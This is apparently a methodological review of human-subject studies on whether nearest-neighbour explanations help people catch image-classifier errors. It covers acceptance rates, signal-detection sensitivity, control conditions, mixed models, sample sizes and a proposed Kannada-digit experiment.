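| EMD-Corr | 84.9% | 50.3% | 67.6% |
| CHM-Corr | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

(The 96.3% and 50.3% are own arithmetic from the overall rates at which people rejected labels.)

People shown plain nearest neighbours rejected only a third of the errors, fewer than people shown no explanation. In one case, both the plain classifier and CHM-Corr mislabelled a bird of the genus *Sayornis* as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw CHM-Corr's patches rejected it.

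People shown plain neighbours told right labels from wrong ones at least as well as the other groups, as measured by sensitivity (the d′ used above for the Kannada results). Sensitivity was about 1.05 with no explanation, 1.35 with plain neighbours and 1.17 with CHM-Corr (calculated here from the pooled percentages). But people with plain neighbours were also much more willing to accept labels, right or wrong. They accepted almost every right label, but because half of the labels were wrong, this willingness cancelled out any gain from higher sensitivity.

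The groups also judged different labels, because each classifier supplied its own. Errors by the plain classifier may be easier or harder to spot than errors by CHM-Corr, whatever the explanation. This could explain why, on ImageNet, people with no explanation were right 81.6% of the time and people shown plain neighbours only 75.8%, the opposite of what the 2021 study found. The 2021 study used one classifier for every group, so it is the better evidence on how neighbours affect judgements of everyday objects.

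A fairer comparison within the 2022 study uses the same classifier with and without its marks. On birds, people's accuracy was 69.7% with CHM-Corr's marks and 65.7% without them. EMD-Corr showed a similar gap, and both differences were significant. On ImageNet, the marks made no significant difference, which agrees with the weak effect of boxes that Kenny and colleagues found on ImageNet photographs in 2023.

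Nguyen and colleagues suggest that marks on the background or on uninformative parts of a bird make people doubt the label. If so, marks help by showing that the classifier relied on poor evidence. The researchers also note that images chosen by comparing patches are more varied than plain nearest neighbours, but this variety can't explain the gap between marked and unmarked versions of the same explanation.

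### Why examples from one class invite acceptance

To judge a label, a person needs to know whether the image resembles the predicted class more than it resembles any other. Five images from the predicted class show only that the image resembles that class. This is usually true even when the label is wrong, since the resemblance often caused the error.

A calculation shows how little such resemblance proves. Suppose that the closest examples look convincing for 95% of right labels and 80% of wrong ones, and that half of all labels are wrong. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a convincing-looking label is right:

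odds = (0.95 / 0.80) × (0.5 / 0.5) = 1.19

Convincing examples raise the probability that the label is right only from 50% to 54%. Someone who considers only how well the examples match will be far more confident. If the examples looked convincing for just 30% of wrong labels, the same match would raise the probability to 76%. But a nearest-neighbour search always looks for the closest match, which makes examples for wrong labels more likely to look convincing.

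Adding an image from a rival class lets people compare the two classes. A person who sees a tern beside five Caspian terns may notice nothing odd. If the screen also shows an elegant tern, the person can consider which species the bird resembles more and look for features that separate the two.

### One neighbour from each likely class

*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with probable-class nearest neighbours (PCNN), which shows the training image closest to the query from each of the classifier's five highest-scoring classes. The usual explanation shows five images from the top class alone, so both take up the same space on the screen.

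When the label is wrong, one of the five images will often show the true class, though the person still has to recognise it. With one of the bird classifiers in the paper, the top class was right for 85.9% of images and the true class was among the top five for 97.5%. So in about 82% of the classifier's errors, one of the five images would show the right species (calculated here from those two figures).

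The researchers recruited 60 lay people from their institution. Each saw 30 bird images, drawn at random from 300 that the classifier had labelled correctly and 300 it had mislabelled. The main text reports 33 people in the group shown examples from one class and 27 in the PCNN group, which fits the number of answers, but an appendix gives 35 and 25.

| | Five neighbours from the predicted class | PCNN |
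|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Correct answers overall | 54.6% | 64.6% |

PCNN more than doubled the share of errors that people rejected, a gain of 27 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% interval runs from roughly 19 to 36 points (this report's calculation from the published means and standard deviations). Overall accuracy rose by 10 points, but that figure is slightly inflated because the first group happened to see more errors. If both groups had seen equal numbers of right and wrong labels, the gain would have been about 8 points.

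PCNN also led people to reject more than twice as many right labels, 20% against 9%. Seeing four rival species may help people tell right labels from wrong ones, or it may simply make them think the classifier is unsure. Sensitivity rises from about 0.58 to 0.82, which favours the first explanation, but the interval for that rise just includes zero even if every answer is treated as independent (own arithmetic). The evidence that PCNN made people more likely to reject labels is much stronger than the evidence that it made them better at judging them.

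A third group could test whether seeing any other species helps people reject errors, or whether those species must be ones the classifier considers likely. This group would see one neighbour from the predicted class and four from species the classifier considers unlikely. If it rejected as many errors as the PCNN group, showing any other species would be enough.

The experiment also lacks a group without examples, so it can't show whether five neighbours from one class are worse than none. The 2022 study suggests that they are worse for catching errors. In that study, people shown bird examples accepted 66.8% of the wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues give this figure as 81.5%, which is the share of all labels, right and wrong, that people accepted.

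### What the trade-off means at real error rates

Half of the labels in these bird experiments were wrong, whereas the PCNN study's classifier is right 88.6% of the time. Applying people's acceptance rates to 1,000 of its ordinary labels gives a different picture (own arithmetic):

| Per 1,000 labels, 886 right and 114 wrong | Five neighbours from the predicted class | PCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted | 89 | 58 |
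| Right labels rejected | 80 | 179 |
| Correct decisions | 83.2% | 76.3% |

With PCNN, people would catch 31 more errors but also reject 99 more right labels. That is worthwhile if missing an error is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right label, which might be so for someone checking for an invasive species but might not be for a bird-watcher. If both mistakes are equally bad, PCNN is better only when more than about 29% of the labels are wrong. Accepting every label would be right 88.6% of the time, more often than either group was.

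These figures depend on people behaving the same way when errors are rare. People might instead accept labels more readily, which would narrow the gap on right labels and lead them to accept more wrong ones.

Applying the same arithmetic to the 2022 bird experiment reverses the order of the explanations. If 15% of the labels were wrong, people would be right about 87% of the time with plain neighbours, 83% with no explanation and 81% with CHM-Corr. How much over-acceptance matters therefore depends a good deal on how many labels are wrong.

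One way to use people better is to accept the classifier's confident labels and have people judge only the rest. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that on ImageNet such a team would be 2.1 percentage points more accurate on average than the classifiers alone. On birds the average gain was only 0.02 points, and with plain neighbours the team was slightly worse than the classifier. People in such a team see a larger share of errors, so examples from rival classes should be most useful there, but the PCNN experiment did not test this.

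### Naming the class instead of accepting it

*CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) tested people on a harder task, choosing one of five species for each photograph of a wild bee. All participants saw the classifier's suggestion. One group also saw an explanation based on visual concepts that an entomologist had proposed, such as "fuzzy orange" or "smooth shiny dark brown".

Unusually, CoProNN's neighbours are artificial pictures of features, or concepts, made by an image generator. The program counts how many pictures of each concept are among the query's nearest neighbours in the classifier's feature space, and concepts with enough neighbours become reasons for the label. The person therefore compares the bee with a description of what its species should look like.

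Each participant judged ten photographs, two of which the classifier had mislabelled. The researchers chose errors for which the explanation supported the wrong species. They excluded people with fewer than four correct answers, which left 41 in the control group and 34 in the other.

| | Suggestion only | Suggestion and CoProNN |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of ten | 8.05 | 8.24 |
| Agreement with wrong suggestions | 29.3% | 23.5% |

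The paper concludes that the explanations help people spot wrong predictions, but neither difference is reliable. The 95% interval for the difference in correct answers runs from about half an answer fewer with explanations to nearly one more. The second row is 24 of 82 wrong suggestions in the control group and 16 of 68 in the explanation group, a gap that chance could easily produce. A study would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (own arithmetic from the published means and standard deviations).

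The result doesn't show that concepts are useless either, because with two errors per person the experiment had little chance of finding a moderate benefit. Both groups agreed with far fewer wrong suggestions than the people who judged birds, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. Seeing four named alternatives gives people a reason to consider them before accepting the suggestion, whatever explanation they are shown.

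### Following advice that may be wrong

Examples can also persuade people in tasks other than image classification. The clearest test is *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), which asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine they had it. In each situation, a fictitious program advised a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual, and the participant chose between the two. The advice was right two thirds of the time. Participants first practised on 18 situations, learning after each choice whether it was correct, and then made 30 scored decisions.

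One group saw only the advice. A second also saw a rule, such as the temperature at which the advice would change. A third saw two past situations, a similar one in which the same advice had proved right and a different one in which the opposite advice had proved right.

Examples and rules both made people follow the advice more often. The effect was clear for examples (p < 0.001) and marginal for rules (p = 0.049), and the two did not differ significantly. The analysis left out one person in the rule group who had followed the advice only a third of the time, and van der Waa and colleagues say this exclusion affected the results. Accuracy rose slightly with both explanations, but not significantly.

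The paper says that the explanations seem to persuade people even when the advice is incorrect, although it doesn't report how often people followed right and wrong advice separately. With only two possible doses, the two averages are enough to work this out:

change in following wrong advice = 1.5 × (change in following overall − change in accuracy)

If following rose by 15 points and accuracy by 5, people would have followed both right and wrong advice 15 points more often. Accuracy would have improved only because there was more right advice than wrong. The study reported a clear rise in following and a small, uncertain rise in accuracy, as we would expect if examples made people follow advice more often whether or not it was right. But with about 15 people in each group, the study can't rule out that examples increased the following of right advice more than wrong advice.

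A separate experiment with 45 other people tested whether explanations helped them predict the program's advice in new situations. Neither rules nor examples helped significantly. Rules helped people identify the factor behind the advice and made them feel they understood the program better. Examples had no significant effect on either. People who felt they understood the program were no better at predicting its advice.

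These examples included a contrasting case but still persuaded people, whereas the rival classes in PCNN made people more doubtful. The type of contrast may explain the difference, since a contrast helps people catch errors only if it can resemble the query more than the example supporting the advice does. In the insulin study's example, the temperature is now 8 degrees, the supporting case was at 7 and the contrasting case was at 31, so the comparison is bound to favour the advice. PCNN's rival classes are all chosen for their resemblance to the query, and one of them may well resemble it more than the predicted class does.

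Examples from other classes may also lower people's opinion of a system. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a game in which a network tries to recognise a sketch. When it failed, users who saw other people's drawings of the object they had been asked to draw felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Other users saw drawings from other classes that resembled their own sketch. These did not always improve their opinion of the system, possibly because they sometimes exposed its limitations.

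The players already knew what they had drawn and that the system had failed, so the study does not test whether people can detect errors. It does suggest a conflict for designers, because the drawings that made the system seem more capable came from a single class, and single-class examples led people to accept wrong bird labels.

### More recent models and evidence

The ImageNet, dog and bird experiments all used labels from ResNet networks or from nearest-neighbour classifiers built on their features. These systems output a label and a confidence score. Current vision-language models can also generate text justifying a label and answering questions about it, so the acceptance rates in these studies may not apply to such models. A person might reject more errors after asking about another candidate species, or fewer if the model generates a fluent description of the predicted one.

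Ford and Keane found in 2025 that typical examples helped people more than close ones. This agrees with the bird results on plain neighbours, though the typical examples, which were digits, still came from only one class. The 2026 experiments on skin diagnosis also fit the earlier pattern of people accepting labels too readily, but they do not show that nearest neighbours cause it.

The PCNN experiment could be adapted to test a vision-language model with a small change. Everyone would judge the same set of the model's right and wrong labels. One group would see the model's written reasons for its label, a second would see its reasons for and against the two most likely labels, and a third would see no reasons. If written reasons work like neighbours from one class, the first group would accept more labels of both kinds, and the second would reject more of both. The reasons would improve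 people's judgement if people rejected more wrong labels with little or no drop in the right labels they accept.

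## Designing a study of explanation quality

Researchers using the same five-point scale have counted opposite results as signs that nearest-neighbour explanations work. In 2021, Kenny and colleagues found that examples made misclassified digits seem less incorrect. Ford and Keane later wrote that this partly mitigated people's perception of the errors, which sounds like a benefit. But in their own 2025 study, Ford and Keane counted lower ratings of errors as the improvement. Between 2021 and 2025, Kenny and colleagues took higher ratings of a few debatable labels as evidence that highlighting helps.

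Whether a higher or lower rating is better depends on the purpose the researchers have in mind. Someone who checks labels for a developer should rate an obvious 6 labelled 0 as wrong, so a lower rating is better. An image of a pot pie decorated with lemons does contain lemons, so a somewhat higher rating for "lemon" may be better. A company that wants customers to forgive its program's mistakes would want every error to look milder. Researchers need to state their purpose before they see the data, or they can present a significant change in either direction as a success.

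| Aim | Good result for a plain 6 labelled 0 | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection | People reject the label | Shares of wrong labels rejected and right labels accepted |
| Understanding | People can tell which other 6s the network will label 0 | Predictions of new classifications |
| Acceptance | People keep using the program if it does better than they do | Choices to use it or not |

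People can come to understand a network without getting better at catching its errors. A participant who learns that some training zeros look like sixes may still reject the label 0 as before, so a correctness rating would not measure what they had learned. Asking people to predict the model's outputs, a method called forward simulation, measures understanding more directly. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes such a test with 200 people and an artificial task in which background knowledge could not help. The explanations were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Some participants predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' own ratings tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. A study of understanding should therefore ask for both predictions and the reasons behind them.

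A score that combines right and wrong advice can hide whether explanations helped people follow the right advice or override the wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measures appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Adding written explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. When most advice is right, people can raise such a score just by following advice more often.

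In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) define a successful explanation as one where the prediction is accurate, the explanation is faithful and meets the user's needs, and the user understands it and uses it properly. By that definition, every explanation of a misclassification fails. This is a sensible warning against making wrong labels persuasive, but researchers can't use the definition to rank two explanations of the same error. To do that, they need a separate criterion for wrong labels, such as how many people reject them.

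### What the comparison group sees

The control condition determines what a difference between groups can mean.

| The comparison group sees | A difference shows | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The image and label only | The whole effect of adding examples | Whether any pictures would have done the same |
| Unrelated images | The effect of relevant images compared with irrelevant ones | Whether the irrelevant ones changed judgements too |
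| Random images from the predicted class | The effect of choosing images that resemble the query | Whether examples are better than none |
| Examples chosen by another method | Which method does better | Whether either is better than none |

Many researchers compare an explanation only with no explanation, and then measure satisfaction. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that this makes almost any explanation look good. They used an assistant that teaches chess concepts, and concluded that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality or correctness.

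A study can also leave out the comparison needed to isolate the explanation's effect. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trial in which five anaesthesiologists looked for patients at risk of low blood oxygen. The doctors did better with a model's predictions and explanations than with their own knowledge alone. They never saw the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions alone may account for the improvement.

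The FGNS study compared two ways of choosing examples and, like the Kannada study of 2022, had no group without any.

### Real errors and invented ones

The Dublin researchers showed participants errors that networks had made over several training runs. This keeps the errors realistic, but no single network made all of them. When participants say how much they trust "the program", they are judging several networks as if they were one. The network also learns different features in each run, so the neighbours shown for an error need to be chosen with the weights from the run that produced it.

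A study can avoid both problems by taking every error from one network and using a larger pool of test images. At the 4% error rate of Ford and Keane's networks, about 1,500 images would yield 60 errors (own arithmetic). Ford and Keane's task was harder because they also had to match the Kannada digits to the MNIST ones.

Invented errors are easier to control than a network's own. The researcher can put them at fixed points in the sequence and give every group the same number, as Nourani and colleagues did with their simulated insect classifier. But the researcher then also decides how obvious each error is and whether the explanation reveals it. If the invented errors are easier to spot than real ones, the study will overestimate how many real errors people catch.

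Showing errors at their real rate is seldom practical. At a rate of 4%, a participant would have to judge 225 labels to see nine errors, whereas Ford and Keane's participants saw nine among 21. But the higher rate may make people more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting results for right and wrong labels separately, and by telling every group what share of the labels is wrong. Otherwise, one group may accept fewer labels only because its examples gave it a worse impression of the classifier.

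### Images are a sample too

An experiment with 100 people and nine misclassified images has a reasonable sample of people but a very small sample of errors. Researchers usually average each person's ratings and compare the averages. This tests whether the result would recur if new people judged the same images, but not whether it would recur with new images.

The highlighting study shows how much the choice of images can matter. Kenny and colleagues had drawn two sets of 12 photographs at random. In one set, four photographs had an average rating of 3.04 with boxes, while the whole set averaged 1.93, so the other eight must have averaged about 1.4. These averages imply a standard deviation of at least 0.8 points between photographs. If both sets varied that much, dividing the photographs at random would typically produce a difference of about 0.3 points between the sets (own arithmetic).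 The paper reports the actual difference of 0.16 points as statistically reliable, but it is only about half that size.

A mixed model is a standard way to allow for this. It treats both the people and the images as samples from larger populations:

rating(i, j) = a + b·E(i) + p(i) + q(j) + r(j)·E(i) + e(i, j)

Here E(i) is 1 if person i sees examples and 0 if not, and b is the average effect of the examples. p(i) is how generously person i rates in general, and q(j) is how correct the label of image j looks to everyone. r(j) is how much the effect of examples on image j differs from b, and e(i, j) is whatever remains. Statisticians call p, q and r random effects because the model estimates how widely they vary instead of treating each one as fixed.

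If both groups judge the same images, q(j) cancels out of the comparison, but r(j) does not. It adds an uncertainty of s/√m to the estimate of b, where s is the standard deviation of the effect across images and m is the number of images. If s is 0.4, nine errors give an uncertainty of 0.13, so the 95% interval extends about 0.26 either side of the estimate, even with an unlimited number of participants. That margin is larger than the 0.17-point effect in the MNIST experiments. With 60 errors, it shrinks to about 0.10. When everyone in a group judges the same single error, no analysis can separate the effect of the condition from the peculiarities of that image.

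### Proxy tasks and preferences

Ratings are also a poor substitute for performance. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested two common shortcuts. In the first, a proxy task, people predict what an AI system will decide instead of making the decision themselves. In the second, they say which explanation they trust or prefer.

Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food, and the question for each was whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was four photographs of plates it treated as similar for half the plates, and a list of the ingredients it had recognised for the other half. In the proxy task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the actual task, 102 people answered the question themselves, 65 of them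 with the AI's recommendation and both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Actual task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Actual task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Actual task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

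In the proxy task, 62% of people preferred the AI that showed similar plates. In the actual task, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, although people caught more of the AI's errors when they saw similar plates. A designer who relied on preference in the actual task would have chosen the explanation with which people caught fewer errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

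They suggest that a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a real decision can skip it to save effort. In a small follow-up that supports this, 11 people did the actual task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Having to talk may have made them pay more attention. The digit studies have a related weakness, because a participant who has to rate a label, and sometimes the explanation too, has more reason to study the neighbours than someone who only needs to know what number is written on a form.

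The evidence that explanations improved accuracy at all is weaker. People were right 74% of the time with explanations and 68% with the recommendation alone (p = 0.02), but only 19 people were in the second group. The published statistics show that the test treated the 84 people's 2,016 answers as if each came from a different person. If answers from the same person have a correlation of just 0.05, the difference is no longer significant (own calculation). The comparison between the two explanations does not have this problem, though it covers only three errors of each kind per person.

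The invented errors may also have made the examples more helpful. In one, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and people could spot the error by comparing the plate with the photographs beside it. Real nearest neighbours may offer no such clue, which could be why examples helped people catch errors here but did not reliably do so with birds and dogs.

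### A trial with professional fraud analysts

Amarasinghe and colleagues used a more realistic setting. Three professional analysts reviewed online purchases for a large merchant, using a fraud model the merchant already had in service. They approved each purchase, declined it or passed it to a senior colleague. Jesus and colleagues (2021) had tested the same three analysts on a set of purchases, half of them fraudulent, and found that explanations improved accuracy. The new study used the actual fraud rate among reviewed purchases, 15%.

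The researchers also measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of the revenue possible, instead of accuracy, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. With their settings, declining a legitimate $100 purchase costs $80, because some customers pay another way and a few never return. Approving a fraudulent one costs $300. Decisions passed to a senior colleague counted as correct but took ten extra minutes.

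The explanations listed the six features that most affected the model's score, according to one of three methods. One placebo condition showed features picked at random, and another showed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Analysts judged 500 purchases in each condition.

| Shown with the purchase details | Revenue lost | Mean time | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
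| Nothing more | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Model's score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The model's score made the analysts faster. The explanations did not significantly improve their decisions, and two of the three slowed them down. Still, the analysts said they were sure of their decision over ten percentage points more often with the explanations than with the score alone. They were less confident with the random and irrelevant features, so they could apparently tell that those were worse, but their decisions did not differ detectably in quality.

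The table also shows why accuracy was the wrong measure for this task. Because 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, approving every purchase would have been about 85% accurate. That is higher than the analysts' accuracy in any condition, but it would have let all the fraud through.

The study is better evidence against a large benefit from explanations than against a small benefit or a small harm. About 75 of the 500 purchases are fraudulent, so a comparison between two conditions would reliably detect only a difference of about 23 percentage points or more in the share of fraud caught (own arithmetic). The drop from 49% with the score alone to about 39% with explanations could therefore be chance or a serious harm. This is a drawback of using a realistic error rate, which leaves few of the cases that matter most.

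The order of the conditions is another weakness. All three analysts saw the purchase details alone first, then the scores, then the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. The researchers acknowledge that the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful features by the time they reached the placebos. The contrast with the 2021 study also cannot be attributed to a single cause, because the fraud rate, the measure of success and the analysts' options all changed together. The explanations were lists of features, so the result does not transfer directly to nearest-neighbour explanations, but the placebo conditions would suit a study of them well.

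### Do people dislike examples?

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues against explaining a system with similar cases unless the system itself decides by comparing cases. One of his reasons is that users seem to dislike such explanations.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested four styles of written explanation for decisions about people, such as loans and insurance. The case-based explanation described to a customer a similar driver, Claire, who had an accident the following year. People tended to find this style less fair and less appropriate than the others, mainly when they saw several styles side by side. Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019), in *Explaining Models*, ran a similar test with more than 160 people and a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In one explanation, the training data contained 10 individuals identical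 to the defendant, of whom 6 had reoffended. Participants judged the case-based style the least fair, partly because they thought so few identical cases were too weak a basis for the decision.

One possible reply is that participants in both studies read a summary of the cases rather than seeing the cases themselves. A person can inspect three handwritten zeros, but not the cases behind a count of 6 out of 10. This reply fits the reoffending study well but the insurance study less well, because Claire was an individual case, though still described in words.

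Even when people are shown the cases themselves, whether they like examples seems to depend on the task, the presentation and the alternatives on offer. Buçinca and colleagues used photographs of similar plates, which people preferred in one task but not in the other. The 2023 highlighting study cites earlier work in which users strongly preferred explanation by example. Liking is also the wrong test if the aim is to catch errors, since people caught more errors with the plates they liked less.

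Dodge's objection about soundness is more serious. A neural network does not decide by looking up neighbours, so an explanation made of neighbours can contradict it. In 16% of the test cases in the reoffending study, fewer than half of the identical individuals had the outcome the model predicted. Dodge treats such contradictions as a defect, but they could warn users that a prediction is doubtful. COLE-HP's neighbours nearly always share the predicted label, so its users would rarely see this warning. Showing the closest images regardless of label would restore the warning, and a study could test whether people then reject more of the model's errors.

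His practical objection applies whatever people think of examples. The developer must still have the training data and be allowed to show it, which may not be the case for medical scans or private records.

### How many participants

The number of participants a study needs depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For two groups of equal size, the number in each is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

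where d is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-tailed test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For d = 0.3, about the size of the effect in the second MNIST experiment, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 175 people in each group.

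| Standardised difference | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.8 | 25 |

Researchers often plan for a larger effect than the one with digits. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) calculated that detecting a medium effect (f = 0.25, or d = 0.5 with two groups) would take 53 people in each of six conditions. Detecting one as small as the digits effect would take nearly three times as many people per condition, by our calculation.

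If everyone judged labels both with and without examples, the study would need considerably fewer people, because each person would serve as their own control. If scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, about 87 people in total would be enough (own arithmetic). But people who have seen neighbours may judge later labels differently even when no neighbours are shown. Binns and colleagues also found that explanation styles mattered mainly to people who had seen several of them, which is another reason for caution.

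Most studies are smaller than this. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviews 121 studies with an average of 95 participants, and 81 of them had fewer than 100. A study of about average size, with two groups of 48, would have 80% power only for a difference of at least about 0.57 standard deviations. Healthcare studies are smaller still, with an average of 34.5 users according to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025). Of the 21 studies in that review with 16 or fewer participants, only six acknowledged the sample size as a limitation. Most studies in the review also wrote their own questionnaires and almost never reused earlier questions, so their results are hard to pool.

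Many explanation methods are never tested with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) reported a human study. The search would have missed studies that used other terms, and not all the papers needed a user study.

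The share of work tested with people is higher in narrower surveys. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) cites a 2021 survey in which experiments with people supported 21% of methods for contrastive explanation. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review in which 97% of papers said that explanations serve users, though most had not tested this with users. But Keane and Kenny's rough 2019 figure of 1% still looks about right for the field as a whole.

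### A study that separates leniency from understanding

The MNIST experiments did not establish whether examples make people more lenient or help them understand the network. A study using Kannada digits and participants who don't know the script could distinguish between these two effects. Such participants miss enough of the network's errors that their judgements have room to improve or get worse. The digits come from six classes that the network often confuses, so that the same kind of error occurs repeatedly.

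**Materials.** The researchers train one network, then randomly select 60 digits from these classes that it labelled correctly and 60 that it labelled incorrectly. Before anyone judges the labels, 50 readers of Kannada view each digit without a label and type the number they see. The researchers use these answers to identify the ambiguous digits.

**Groups.** Each participant is assigned at random to one of four conditions:

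| Condition | Shown beside the digit and its label |
|---|---|
| Label only | Nothing |
| Unrelated | Three random training digits from other classes |
| Same class | Three random training digits from the predicted class |
| Nearest | The three nearest neighbours |

Everyone reads the same instructions, which say that the program learned from digits labelled by people and that half of the labels in the task are wrong. A typical image of each class stays on the screen throughout.

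In the first task, each participant judges 20 right and 20 wrong labels, drawn at random from the 120. They answer yes or no to a question such as "Is this digit a *mūru*?", which names the numeral the network chose. The question avoids the word "correct", which they could take to mean "correct, given what the program learned". Participants earn a small bonus for each right answer, which gives them a reason to be accurate.

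In the second task, each participant sees 20 new digits without labels or neighbours and predicts how the network will classify each one. The network misclassifies ten of them. After each prediction, the participant explains in one sentence why the network would give that answer. Participants who have learned how the network tends to classify digits should predict more of its mistakes than the label-only group does, and give reasons that match the training data.

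The researchers calculate each person's sensitivity from the shares of right and wrong labels they accept in the first task. Someone who accepts all 20 right labels would have an infinite score, so the calculation needs a correction. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) gives a common one, which adds 0.5 to the number of accepted labels and 1 to the number of trials. The share becomes 20.5/21, or 0.976, instead of 1. Calculating sensitivity also requires assuming that judgements follow a normal curve. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses A′, an alternative without that assumption. Reporting both measures would show whether the assumption affects the results.

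The main test is a mixed model of the yes or no answers:

z(chance of accepting) = a + b·R + c·E + k·R·E + person and image terms

R is ½ for a right label and −½ for a wrong one, and E is 1 for the group with nearest neighbours and 0 for the comparison group. The coefficient b is then the comparison group's sensitivity. A positive c means neighbours make people more willing to accept any label, and a positive k means neighbours help people tell right labels from wrong ones. One of the image terms measures how much the neighbours' effect varies from digit to digit.

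An invented example shows how different the two outcomes would look:

| | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Neighbours make people more lenient | 86% | 60% | 0.84 | −0.67 |
| Neighbours improve judgement | 84% | 44% | 1.14 | −0.42 |

In the second row, people have become equally lenient towards both kinds of label, but acceptance rises by ten points for wrong labels and only six for right ones. Someone comparing the percentages might wrongly conclude that examples mainly affect errors. The ceiling on ratings of right labels in the MNIST experiments encourages the same kind of mistake. The model avoids it because it uses positions on the normal curve instead of percentages.

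The other groups help to explain any change. If people in the same-class and nearest groups are equally lenient, the cause is probably the repeated label rather than the resemblance. If the unrelated group accepts fewer labels than the label-only group, part of the apparent rise in acceptance in the MNIST experiments may have been due to lower acceptance in the control group. If sensitivity stays the same but people with neighbours predict more of the network's mistakes in the second task, they have learned something about the network that does not help them check its labels.

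**Size.** The two main comparisons are between the nearest group and each of the label-only and same-class groups. Testing each comparison at the 2.5% level keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5%, but raises the number of people needed to detect a standardised difference of 0.3 from 175 to about 211 per group, or 844 in all. Each digit would get about 70 judgements in each condition. If people's sensitivity scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6, the study could detect a change in sensitivity of roughly 0.18. A session would take about 15 minutes. Participants in *Explanation Navigator* received $6.10 for a session of that length, so at the same rate the main study would cost about $5,150 before bonuses and the recruitment site's fees (own arithmetic).
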